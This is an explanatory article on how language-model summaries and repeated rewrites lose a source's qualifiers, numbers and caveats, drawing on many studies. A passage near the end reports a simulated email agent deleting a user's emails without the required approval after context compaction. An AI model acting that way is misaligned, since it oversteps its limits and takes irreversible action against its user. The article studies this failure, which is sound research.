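# Loss of source fidelity in model-generated summaries, and how to measure it

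## What source fidelity means and how a rewrite can lose it

Source fidelity is the degree to which a rewritten text makes the same claims as its source, with the same scope, numbers and certainty. It applies to summaries written by humans too, but it has become a pressing concern because people now use language models to condense papers, reports and whole document collections, then read the summary instead of the original. Other models also read these summaries. A reader who never opens the original is unlikely to notice that a number changed or that a limit on the finding was left out.

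Take an invented trial of a blood pressure drug, whose published result reads:

> In 412 adults aged 65 or over with mild hypertension, drug A lowered systolic pressure by 4.1 mmHg more than placebo over 12 weeks (95% CI 0.6 to 7.6). The trial was not designed to detect effects on stroke.

A model condenses this to one sentence:

> Drug A lowers blood pressure in older adults by about 4 mmHg.

Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The 95% confidence interval (CI) is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, here from a trivial 0.6 mmHg to a substantial 7.6 mmHg.

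The summary has lost most of the source's qualifiers, although it reads well and few people would call it wrong at a glance. A qualifier is a word or phrase that limits a claim's scope or certainty, such as a population, a duration or the word "may". The first sentence of the source has five: the age limit, the mild hypertension, the comparison with placebo, the 12 weeks and the interval. The summary keeps only the age limit, in a looser form. A caveat is a separate statement in the source that limits what its result shows. The summary also omits the drug A paper's caveat, which is the sentence about stroke.

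### How a model writes a summary

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source. An abstractive summary consists of newly written ones, and that is what a language model normally produces when someone asks it to summarise. The model receives the source and an instruction, and builds the summary one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the words already written. The software picks one and appends it, and the step repeats. For a source D and a summary S made of tokens s₁ to sₙ, the log-probability of the whole summary is a sum over the steps:

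log P(S | D) = Σₜ log P(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁, D)

In the classic method of training a summariser, developers show the model documents paired with human-written summaries and adjust it to raise the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the words in those summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this objective does not necessarily reward a faithful summary. Each term in the sum measures only how well the model predicted one word. A model that favours "lowers" where the human wrote "may lower" scores worse on only a word or two. Favouring a synonym of the human's word would lower its score by roughly the same amount, although it would not change the claim.

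The training pairs make the problem worse. Maynez and colleagues used BBC articles, each paired with the introductory sentence a journalist wrote for it, and that sentence often included a true detail missing from the rest of the article. For example, an article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London never gave the year of the election, but the journalist's sentence included "2016". A model trained on such pairs also produced "2016", which was correct, but in the same sentence it gave the candidate's name as "Zac Goldwin".

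Annotators checked single-sentence, model-written summaries of 500 of these articles and found that more than 70% of the summaries contained content the article did not support. Those models are many generations old, so the rate is out of date. Outside knowledge can still enter a summary, however, because the probability of each word depends on both the source and what the model learned in training, and nothing in the finished sentence shows which words came from where.

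### Compiled corpora and retrieval

A compiled page is one that a model writes from one or more sources and that people or models later read instead of those sources. A compiled corpus is a collection of these pages. The best-known design comes from *LLM Wiki*, a note that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published on 4 April 2026. Readers are meant to paste it into an AI agent, which then works out the details with them. The design has three layers. The raw sources are articles, papers and data files that the model reads but never changes. The wiki is a folder of linked text files that the model writes and maintains: summaries, pages on people and concepts, comparisons and an overview. The schema is a file of instructions for laying out the wiki and handling new sources.

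When the user adds a source, the model reads it, writes a summary page and revises the other pages it affects, perhaps 10 to 15 in all. When the user asks a question, the model consults an index, opens the relevant wiki pages and writes an answer with citations. The user can save a good answer to the wiki as a new page. The model also occasionally runs what Karpathy calls a lint, after the programmers' term for an automatic check of code. It looks for contradictions between pages, claims that newer sources have superseded, missing links and pages that nothing links to.

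No item on that list has the model compare a page with its source. If one page has "older adults" for the drug A trial and three others repeat it, the lint won't flag it. Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time and read the summaries as they come, so a person reviews the step where details can be lost, but the note also allows for adding many at once with less supervision. A commenter on the note, lidorshimoni, asked how, with constant rewriting, users "prevent the original nuance from getting compressed out", and suggested anchoring claims with exact quotations from the raw files.

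People have built such wikis at very different scales. In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, the technology journalist Casey Newton describes one for a reporting beat. The personal knowledge base in *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) has 709 pages. To help the agent choose which pages to open, the experimenters gave each one a one-line summary, which rewrote a page that was itself a rewrite. In *Retrieval as Reasoning*, Ming, Li and colleagues at WeChat (2026) compiled the source passages of a question-answering benchmark into 5,825 linked pages and stored the full originals alongside them.

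The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering each question from passages fetched from the original documents when the question is asked. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, divide the work into stages. Before any question arrives, software cuts the documents into chunks and indexes them. When a question comes in, the system may rephrase it or split it up. It then searches the index and selects chunks, and the model writes an answer from the question and those chunks. The designer fixes the order of these steps in a traditional system, while in an agent-driven one the model decides as it goes whether to search, for what, and how often. Either way, the knowledge is "indexed but never consolidated", as Miteski (2026) puts it in *Memory as Metabolism*. Karpathy likewise complains that with RAG the model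 has to piece the material together afresh for every question.

Under RAG, the answering model reads the paper's original wording, so its answer is the only rewrite. With a compiled wiki, it reads a page that is already a rewrite of the paper, so its answer is the second. RAG can still lose a caveat when software cuts documents at a fixed length. The cut may fall between the two sentences of the drug A passage, and a search for the drug's effect on blood pressure may then return the result without the caveat. The two designs also overlap. Some RAG systems that Tang and colleagues review, including RAPTOR and GraphRAG, have a model summarise groups of chunks or facts while building the index and later answer from those summaries, which are effectively compiled pages.

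### Fidelity, truth, completeness and readability

Fidelity concerns only the relation between a rewrite and its source. If the drug A researchers used faulty pressure cuffs and the drug does nothing, a careful summary of their paper would be faithful but false. A model might also add to its summary that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke. That is true, but the source does not support it. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of errors in model-written summaries, includes a similar example. When the source passage reads "water has a smell", a summary that states "water is odorless" is correct but unfaithful.

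*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) proposes that human raters test a sentence s against a source P by asking whether an ordinary hearer would agree with "According to P, s". The rater first fills in any missing context, so that "It lowers it by about 4" becomes a full statement about drug A and blood pressure, and reads the sentence as of a stated time. The rater doesn't need to know whether P is right, which is much of the method's appeal. According to *Attributed Question Answering* (2022), it is extremely hard to judge whether anything but the simplest claim is factual, but a reader who has the source can inspect it and decide how far to trust it. Errors in the sources are a separate problem, which that study did not address.

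Maynez and colleagues accept a less strict standard, under which a summariser may draw on background knowledge if the result is factual. That is reasonable for a news digest but works badly for a page with citations, because readers will assume the cited paper found whatever was added. The same study also found that more than 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong, which is a reason for caution about the looser standard.

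Fidelity is different from completeness, since every summary leaves things out. A summary of the drug A trial that omits the number of participants is less complete, but its claim still covers the same people, whereas omitting "with mild hypertension" changes whom the claim covers. An omission damages fidelity when the missing detail would have changed what a reader concludes from the rest. Identifying such details takes some judgement about who the reader is and what they want to know.

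How well a summary reads doesn't show whether it is faithful to its source. The example summaries that Maynez and colleagues printed were all fluent and on topic, including one that called Sadiq Khan, Goldsmith's likely Labour rival, a "former London mayor".

### Entailment and contradiction

Checking fidelity requires a rule for when a source supports a claim. Researchers borrow this rule from linguistics, where a source entails a claim if a reader who accepts the source must also accept the claim. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) distinguishes a strict version of entailment from a working one. The strict version requires the claim to hold in every possible situation in which the source holds, and ordinary paraphrase often fails that standard. The guidelines for an early test set therefore allowed inferences that are very probable but not certain,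 though they required annotators to reject a claim if any part of it could not be inferred. In one example from that set, a team "conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries", and the annotators accepted that it interviewed more than 60,000 adults, even though some adults could have been interviewed twice. By the same working rule, 4.1 mmHg in the drug A paper entails "about 4 mmHg".

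Logically, a source and a claim contradict each other when they cannot both be true. The working definition is again looser. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) counts two sentences as contradictory when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" count as contradictory, although each could have sold the other a boat. The sentences must also concern the same thing. A diameter of 25 miles for Pluto's moon does not contradict one of 5,100 km for Titan, and 4.1 mmHg in the drug A trial would not contradict 6 mmHg in another trial of the drug. On a page that combines several trials, a checker has to work out which trial a number belongs to before calling it wrong.

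Many claims are neither entailed nor contradicted by the source. "Drug A prevents strokes" is one example, because the trial was not designed to detect an effect on stroke and the paper therefore gives no evidence for or against the claim. Much of the literature uses "hallucination" for both contradictions and unsupported claims like this one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the source and "extrinsic" if it cannot be verified from the source. The survey's examples are based on an article reporting that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. In a summary of that article, the claim that the FDA rejected the vaccine is an intrinsic hallucination. The claim that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is extrinsic, because the article does not mention the subject. A check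 that looks only for contradictions would miss this second error.

### Five kinds of loss

Variants of the drug A summary show the main ways in which a rewrite can depart from its source.

| Kind of loss | Variant of the summary | What happened | Relation to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | In adults aged 65 or over with mild hypertension, drug A lowered systolic pressure by 4.1 mmHg more than placebo over 12 weeks. | The interval and the stroke caveat are gone. | Entailed |
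| Altered number | In adults aged 65 or over with mild hypertension, drug A lowered systolic pressure by 7.6 mmHg more than placebo over 12 weeks. | The upper end of the interval has replaced the estimate. | Contradicted |
| Unsupported addition | Drug A lowered systolic pressure by about 4 mmHg more than placebo and had few side effects. | The source has nothing on side effects. | Neither |
| Overgeneralisation | Drug A lowers blood pressure in adults. | The claim now covers every age and every level of blood pressure. | Neither |
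| Raised certainty | The trial proved that drug A lowers systolic pressure by 4 mmHg in older adults with mild hypertension. | An estimate with a wide interval has become a settled figure. | Neither |

An altered number tends to appear in a claim that is otherwise correct. *SEVA* (2026), which presents a system for checking claims against sources, gives the example of the claim "500 participants from 12 countries" and a source that reports 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The system has to accept the number of participants and reject the number of countries. The 7.6 in the table is harder to catch because it does appear in the source, so a program that only searched for the digits would find them.

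A summary can overgeneralise just by changing "lowered", which reports what happened in one trial, to "lowers", which describes the drug in general. The general claim may well turn out to be true of 40-year-olds, so it does not contradict the paper, but the trial enrolled nobody of that age. Raised certainty is even harder to notice, because a summary can cause it by leaving out the interval, without using a word like "proved". In the drug A paper, the interval extends 3.5 mmHg on either side of the estimate. A reader who sees only "4 mmHg" cannot tell that the data also fit an effect too small to matter to a patient.

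The kinds overlap, as the model's original sentence shows: "Drug A lowers blood pressure in older adults by about 4 mmHg". The number is acceptable under the working rule for entailment, but the population now includes older people with normal or very high blood pressure. Deleting a qualifier widens the claim it limited, so the same edit looks like an omission to someone who starts from the source and an overgeneralisation to someone who starts from the summary.

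### Checking in two directions

A support check starts from the summary and tests whether each of its claims follows from the source. An omission check starts from the source and tests whether each important fact survives in the summary. Both usually begin by breaking a text into atomic claims, which each state one fact and are worded so that a checker can judge them on their own.

The drug A source breaks into seven:

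- 412 adults took part.
- They were 65 or over.
- They had mild hypertension.
- Systolic pressure fell by 4.1 mmHg more on drug A than on placebo.
- The comparison covered 12 weeks.
- The 95% interval ran from 0.6 to 7.6 mmHg.
- The researchers did not design the trial to detect effects on stroke.

The omission variant in the table contains four of these seven facts: the age, the hypertension, the effect and the duration. All four follow from the source, so the variant gets a perfect score on a support check. It scores four out of seven on an omission check, and the missing facts include the caveat. Conversely, a text that copies the whole source and adds "Drug A prevents strokes" gets a perfect score on the omission check but fails the support check.

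A support check is also easier to pass when a summary contains less. "A trial tested drug A" would score perfectly. The omission check has a different weakness, because someone must first decide what counts as important. If every fact counts equally, omitting the number of participants lowers the score as much as omitting the warning about stroke, though hardly any patient would consider them equally important.

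The result of a support check also depends on how strict it is. A lenient check would probably pass the model's original sentence, since the trial did find a fall of about 4 mmHg in older adults. A strict check would fail it for leaving out hypertension and using the present tense. The sentence fails an omission check either way.

### Three links in a compiled corpus

In a compiled corpus the same two directions apply, but there is now a page between the paper and the answer. This gives three links to test:

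- answer to page: does each claim in the answer follow from the wiki page that it cites?
- page to paper: does each claim on the page follow from the original source?
- paper to page: does each important fact in the original source survive on the page?

Suppose the wiki page on drug A reads "Drug A lowers blood pressure in adults by about 4 mmHg", and a user asks whether the drug would work for a 40-year-old. The model answers "Yes, by about 4 mmHg" and cites the page. The answer-to-page link holds, since 40-year-olds are adults. The page-to-paper link is broken because the trial covered only people aged 65 or over. The paper-to-page link is also broken because the page leaves out the duration, the interval and the caveat. Checking the answer only against the cited page would miss both problems.

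Checking an answer against a wiki page therefore gives no information about whether the page is faithful to the paper. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, a preregistered comparison of the two designs, Cochran (2026) states that the claim-by-claim analysis tested wiki answers against excerpts from wiki pages and did not measure the accuracy of those pages. The RAG answers cited original text, so the same procedure tested fidelity to the papers for RAG but only agreement with an intermediate text for the wiki.

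There is also work on the other links. In the system that Ming and colleagues built, a model checks newly written pages against the archived sources, which covers the link between page and paper, and the system's log of root causes includes over-generalising from a source passage. However, the content errors it looks for are unsupported facts and contradictions between pages, and neither category includes a qualifier left out of the page. *WiCER* (Huerta, 2026) also located the trouble between paper and page, in answers that failed because the compiling model had dropped the fact, so no search of the wiki could have found it.

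Evaluators can also skip the page and grade the answer against the papers. In *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026), which compared a course wiki with RAG, a judge graded every answer against the full corpus. This grading can catch an error introduced at any link, but a low grade alone does not show which one. It also cannot detect a loss that none of the questions covers, and the study asked 59 questions.

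## Why shortening and repeated rewriting lose information

In a wiki like Karpathy's, the model may rewrite a page many times, since it revises the page whenever a relevant new source arrives. Some reading tools also build summaries from other summaries. *TreeReader* (2025), a program for reading academic papers, has a model summarise each subsection, then summarise those summaries for each section, and so on up to the whole paper. Information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, describes limits on what source information can survive repeated rewriting or summarising.

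### The data-processing inequality

Suppose a reader has a question Q, whose answer is A. The mutual information I(A; X | Q) is the average amount by which reading a text X reduces the reader's uncertainty about A. Its unit is the bit. A text that settles a yes-or-no question provides one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If a model writes a page W from a source X and from nothing else, then

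I(A; W | Q) ≤ I(A; X | Q)

By the data-processing inequality, the page W cannot carry more information about the answer than its source X does. W came only from X, so someone who already has X learns nothing more about the answer from W. Having both texts therefore gives exactly as much information about the answer as having X alone, and having W alone cannot give more than having both.

Under the inequality, a copy loses nothing, and neither does a summary that keeps everything relevant to Q. But a rewrite made only from an earlier version cannot recover what that version omitted. If a page leaves out the length of a trial, for example, a model writing a second page from the first alone cannot supply it. *ConCise* (2026), a method for RAG systems that search several times before answering, applies this to a running summary that the model rewrites after every search. A fact from the first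 search remains only if every later rewrite includes it. If the model instead keeps a list of notes and only adds to it, each note stays as the model first wrote it.

The condition "from nothing else" usually fails with language models, because they also draw on what they learned in training. If M stands for that knowledge, the upper limit becomes I(A; X, M | Q), which can be higher than the limit set by the source alone. A model trained on a well-known paper may restore a detail that an earlier summary dropped, but it may also replace the detail with a typical one. For example, a model rewriting a page that omits the length of the drug A trial might add "over 12 weeks" because similar trials often last that long. That would be correct here, but the same guess would be wrong for an eight-week trial.

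*MaxIM* (2026), a method for training models to update a summary as new text arrives, includes a measure of how loosely the input determines the summary. The measure is the total unpredictability of the model's summaries minus the part that the input accounts for. It is an imperfect guide to invented content because it includes harmless variation in wording and misses any addition that the model makes every time.

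### Length, loss and the choice of questions

Rate-distortion theory, unlike the data-processing inequality, takes length into account. The "rate" is the size of the compressed version, and the "distortion" is the loss. For any given size, no compression method can reduce the loss below a certain minimum.

Calculating that minimum requires a definition of loss, and a natural one for text is the rate of wrong answers to readers' questions. Which summary loses less therefore depends on what readers ask. The one-sentence summary "Drug A lowers blood pressure in older adults by about 4 mmHg" is lossless for a reader who asks whether blood pressure went up or down, but useless for one who asks how long the trial lasted. A sentence of the same length that gave little besides the duration would answer the second question but not the first.

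Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply this theory to the memory of language models. In their account, a summary, a trimmed prompt and a compressed internal cache are all attempts at one problem, which is to minimise the expected error on future questions with a memory of at most B bits. They combine the data-processing inequality with Fano's inequality, a standard result that links uncertainty to error, and derive a floor:

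P(error) ≥ (H(A | Q) − B − 1) / log₂ N

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer before reading, in bits, and N is the number of possible answers. The floor applies when the memory is smaller than the information the question requires. Suppose a question has 1,024 equally likely answers, or 10 bits of uncertainty, and the memory holds 4 bits. The answer will then be wrong at least half the time, since (10 − 4 − 1) / 10 = 0.5, no matter how good the model that reads the memory is. Prior knowledge is again the exception because, as Colaco and Lahjouji note, facts already stored in a model's weights need no space in its memory.

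Ordinary summaries are far from this floor. Keeping "with mild hypertension" takes only three words, so when a paragraph-long summary drops it, the length limit probably did not force the loss. The floor matters more when a model condenses a long document or conversation into a few lines.

A compiled page is also at a disadvantage because the model writes it before anyone has asked the question. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate this disadvantage as H(Q), the uncertainty about which question will come, which is 4 bits for 16 equally likely questions. The estimate looks too low for unrelated questions. If each of the 16 has its own 10-bit answer, a page that can answer any of them needs 160 bits, whereas a writer who knew the question in advance would need only 10. RAG avoids this disadvantage by selecting passages after the question arrives. Colaco and Lahjouji also emphasise reversibility, meaning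 whether a system can go back for what it dropped. A summary is reversible only if the original is kept.

### The arithmetic of repetition

If a qualifier survives each rewrite with probability p, it survives n rewrites with probability pⁿ. For example, a qualifier with a 0.95 chance of surviving each rewrite has about a 0.60 chance of surviving ten. Someone comparing a page with its previous version could easily miss the loss of one qualifier in twenty, but after ten rewrites about four in ten would be gone.

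| Survival per rewrite | After 3 rewrites | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

A claim with several qualifiers is more likely to lose at least one of them. If each of five qualifiers independently has a 0.95 probability of surviving each rewrite, the chance that all five survive ten rewrites is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08.

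The calculation assumes that every rewrite carries the same risk of losing a qualifier, whatever happened in earlier ones. This is wrong if some qualifiers are more likely to survive than others. Suppose half of them always survive and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.90. The average loss in the first rewrite is still 5%, but about half remain after 50 rewrites, compared with 8% under a constant 5% loss rate. Loss slows as the vulnerable qualifiers disappear. The risk also changes with length, since a model that must halve the text each time has to cut something, while a model given an already short text may leave it nearly unchanged. One bad rewrite can also remove several qualifiers at once.

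*MaxIM* shows that if no single update loses more than ε bits of relevant information, then t updates lose at most tε bits, even if the loss varies from one update to the next. The actual loss may be much smaller.

Repeated rewriting does not always lose information. *Chain of Summaries* (2025), for example, improves a summary by testing it with generated questions over several rounds. The arithmetic applies to chains in which each writer sees only the previous writer's text.

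### People summarising medical papers in succession

A summary at the end of a chain is usually both shorter than the source and several rewrites away from it, and either could explain a missing fact. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated the two effects using human writers. They paid online workers to shorten 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. One worker cut an abstract to 1,000 characters, another cut that summary to 500, and others continued the chain through 250 and 125 to 64 characters, about the length of the one-sentence drug A summary. Each abstract had eight such chains. In the control condition, workers shortened the original abstract directly to each of the same lengths, again eight times. Any difference between a chain and its control at the same length comes from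 the repeated rewriting.

Other workers then judged whether each summary captured a given fact fully, captured its essence, missed it or contradicted it. Three people judged each fact, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand.

The chains did worse than the controls, most of all in representing the paper's conclusion. The share of conclusions represented correctly was lower in the chains by about 25 percentage points according to the study's introduction, but by more than 15 according to its results section. Conclusions also made up a smaller share of the facts that 64-character summaries captured fully (4% in the chains, 13% in the controls), while details about the participants made up a larger share (29% in the chains, 14% in the controls). One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed after adjustment for smoking and other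 factors. In one chain, this finding became harder to follow as the summaries got shorter, and the last summary contradicted the paper.

As the chains went on, key phrases became more likely to survive each further step, while facts became less likely to. A summary could therefore keep a paper's vocabulary but lose its facts.

Repetition sometimes helped. When the researchers looked only at summaries written from the best text of the previous step, most kinds of fact survived at least as well as in the controls, though the conclusion and the main description of the treatment did not. A clear intermediate text may be easier to summarise than an abstract full of jargon. Workers who scored well on a quiz about the topic lost fewer facts when they summarised the abstract directly, but in the chains their advantage in keeping facts was not statistically significant.

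### Models rewriting their own output

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran chains of 100 steps in which a model translated a short English text into another language and back. Their main tests used 450 texts from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Another model split each output into atomic claims and checked them against the original. Factual accuracy fell least in chains through French and most in chains through Thai. One Thai chain began with a lorry driver who was fined after a fallen load wrote off a £50,000 car. By step 100, the text described $50,000 in compensation paid to a small car that a rock had hit. When two models shared a chain that ran through four other languages at every step, the original supported only about 5% of the claims after ten steps.

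The experimenters tested two remedies, each on 30 news articles. The first was lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how often the model picks a less probable word. Close to zero, accuracy slipped during the first two steps and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. The second was a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail, which also preserved more information. Both results come from translation, which does not require the model to shorten anything, and none of the study's models had more than nine billion parameters. A side test on rephrasing 30 articles also showed steady factual loss, with no clear levelling-off by step 100.

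In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested a chain closer to summarisation. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received that message with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They repeated the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details.

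On average, 8.8 details survived, and nearly all the loss came in the first 20 steps. A constant rate of loss ending at 8.8 would have left about 21 details at step 20, but the chains were already close to nine by then. The pattern fits a mixture of details that last and details that are lost quickly. The name of the city survived in every chain, while hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step, and percentages and quotations disappeared almost as quickly. At the end, the experimenters asked the model to write up the message for a human reader, which restored almost nothing. The data-processing inequality implies this result for an invented story that no model could have seen in training.

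The story also shrank to about 50 words. The model was never asked to cut the original to 50 words in one step, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from repetition. The experiment tested only one model and one short text. Compared with the original, people in a follow-up rated text from the end of such chains as more credible and polished but recalled fewer facts from it.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, from very hedged to absolutely certain. The versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, and after 100 steps all had converged near 4.4. Theories of human transmission, as summarised in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), predict something similar. They hold that content drifts away from the evidence and towards what learners already expect when each learner sees only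 the previous learner's output. This drift raises the certainty of a cautious scientific claim.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often single sentences became more certain over five successive paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences from radiology reports more certain than the original after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In sentences reporting scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. The radiology text had about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, so later paraphrases had more to remove, but the study did not establish that this caused the difference.

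When Belem and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable word, distortion of certainty rose by 9% to 20%, mostly towards more confidence. This result on temperature seems to conflict with the translation study, but the two studies measured different things, and both results can hold. If "is" is more probable than "may be", always choosing the most probable word will consistently remove the hedge, even as it keeps names and events stable.

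Damage from repeated edits can accumulate unevenly, which matters for anyone planning spot checks. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models make reversible edits to real documents, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them. A perfect model would return the original. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 had lost an average of about 25% of the content. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after the first two edits. If its score had kept falling by the same proportion every two edits, it would have ended at 56%, but it ended at 71.5%.

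The losses were also uneven, which the average doesn't show. About 80% or more of each model's total loss came from occasional failures that each lost at least ten points in one round trip. Half of the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 had no such failure in 20 edits, so a few clean rewrites are weak evidence that the next one will be clean. In these three models, most of the loss was altered content, which is harder to notice than missing content. These were editing tasks with no instruction to summarise, and the rates date quickly. GPT-4o, which is about 16 months older than GPT 5.4, finished at 14.7%.

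### Repeated compaction of conversations

AI assistants already routinely produce summaries of summaries. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long conversation approaches the limit, the software has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, a step known as compaction. A long project may go through several compactions.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, simulated repeated compression with ten software-development conversations of roughly 50,000 to 65,000 tokens. In each cycle they compressed the text to a sixth of its length, added about 60,000 tokens of new conversation, and asked questions about the original. A small open model answered 90.1% of the 1,146 questions correctly with the full conversation available, 43.2% after one cycle, 36.8% after three, and 11.8% with no context.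 Most of the loss again came in the first cycle, but the design does not separate the facts lost in summarizing from those that the new conversation made harder to find.

The user's general preferences seemed to survive best. After three cycles, the model correctly answered 62.0% of the questions about them, compared with 31.5% of the questions about project facts. Much of that difference reflects what the model could guess, because without any context it correctly answered 31.8% of the preference questions and only 7.7% of the project questions.

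In a smaller test, Colaco and Lahjouji had a model with 1.5 billion parameters read a long document containing twelve facts. When the model repeatedly overwrote its memory with a new summary, a process called compaction, it recalled 33% to 56% of the facts, and it did worst when compaction was most frequent. When it kept the original passages and fetched the relevant one for each question, it recalled about 95%. Their theory predicts that errors grow more than proportionally with the number of compactions. The test showed heavy loss at every compaction frequency, which is not enough to confirm that prediction.

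Severe compression does not always produce false answers. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a test in which Claude compressed 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. When asked about 20 of the facts, it answered eight correctly and said that it no longer had the other twelve. Eight is surprisingly many, since only about 54 of the 2,000 facts would fit into 3,000 characters at their original length. Either the list had patterns that a summary could state briefly, or the model already knew some of the facts.

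Losses can be much smaller when the content is limited and clearly useful. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, most models kept 92% to 100% of their computed values each time they rewrote their working memory. Even so, a model that kept 92% at each rewrite would have only 43% of the original values left after ten rewrites.

The kind of content also affects what survives compaction in real sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 coding sessions between people and agents, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. About 81% of the constraints survived. Instructions about how to work or what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover a lost description from the code it has already written, but that code doesn't show what the user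 prohibited.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) simulated an email agent, following reports that an agent had begun deleting a user's emails after its software compacted a large inbox. The simulated agent needed the user's approval before deleting anything, and the user never gave it. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but deleted emails in 30 of 100 continuations afterwards. Adding the approval requirement back to the compacted text reduced that to 13, so the missing instruction accounted for only part of the behaviour.

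## Experiments that compare summaries with the papers they summarise

Even a model's first summary of a paper can claim more than the paper does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested this in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts.

Peters and Chin-Yee had the models summarise 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. Half of the abstracts came from four medical journals, including the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and half from four journals that cover many sciences, including *Nature* and *Science*. The full articles all reported clinical studies. Four of the models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, were in wide use when the study began in January 2024. They added six newer models in March 2025.

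### Three signs of a broader claim

Two researchers coded the conclusions of every original and every summary, looking for three signs of a broad claim:

- a generic statement, which is in the present tense, has no quantifier such as "many" or "75%", and describes a whole category ("Drug A lowers blood pressure")
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would have tied it to the people studied ("Most older adults benefit from drug A")
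- a recommendation ("Doctors should consider drug A for older patients")

A text counted as generalised if it had at least one of these signs and as restricted if it had none. A third researcher, who did not know where the summaries came from, coded 100 texts separately. Agreement was high, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The cases vary a lot in seriousness, though the coding does not distinguish between the following two. In one abstract, weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, in a sentence that gave no dose, duration or comparison. Another abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults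 with obesity. DeepSeek wrote "is associated" and kept the population and the comparison.

### Net counts and specific cases

Peters and Chin-Yee report two counts. The net count is the number of generalised summaries minus the number of generalised originals. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalised. When asked simply to summarise them, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 generalised summaries, so its net count is 45. The count of specific cases compares each summary with its own abstract. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 restricted abstracts and narrowed three generalised ones, which gives the same net count of 45.

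The net count can hide changes in scope because broadened and narrowed conclusions cancel out. Claude 2 changed the scope of 23 of the 200 abstracts, broadening 10 conclusions and narrowing 13. Its net count should therefore be −3, although the published table gives 0. A reader who saw only the 0 might think Claude 2 had kept the scope of every abstract.

| Model, on 100 medical abstracts | Broadened, simple prompt | Narrowed, simple prompt | Net, simple prompt | Net, prompt asking for accuracy |
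|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | 21 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | 20 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 11 | 4 |

The study's headline range of 26% to 73% comes from the net counts for the three models at the top of the table. These are percentages of all 100 abstracts, but only the 80 restricted abstracts could be broadened, so the percentages understate how often a model broadened a conclusion when it could. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of those 80, or 89%.

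The odds ratios, however, make the change sound larger than it is. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one such figure by another. LLaMA 3.3 has an odds ratio of 39 against the original abstracts, which the study describes as 39 times more likely. In the raw counts for medical abstracts, the share of generalised texts rose from 20% to 89%, a little over four times.

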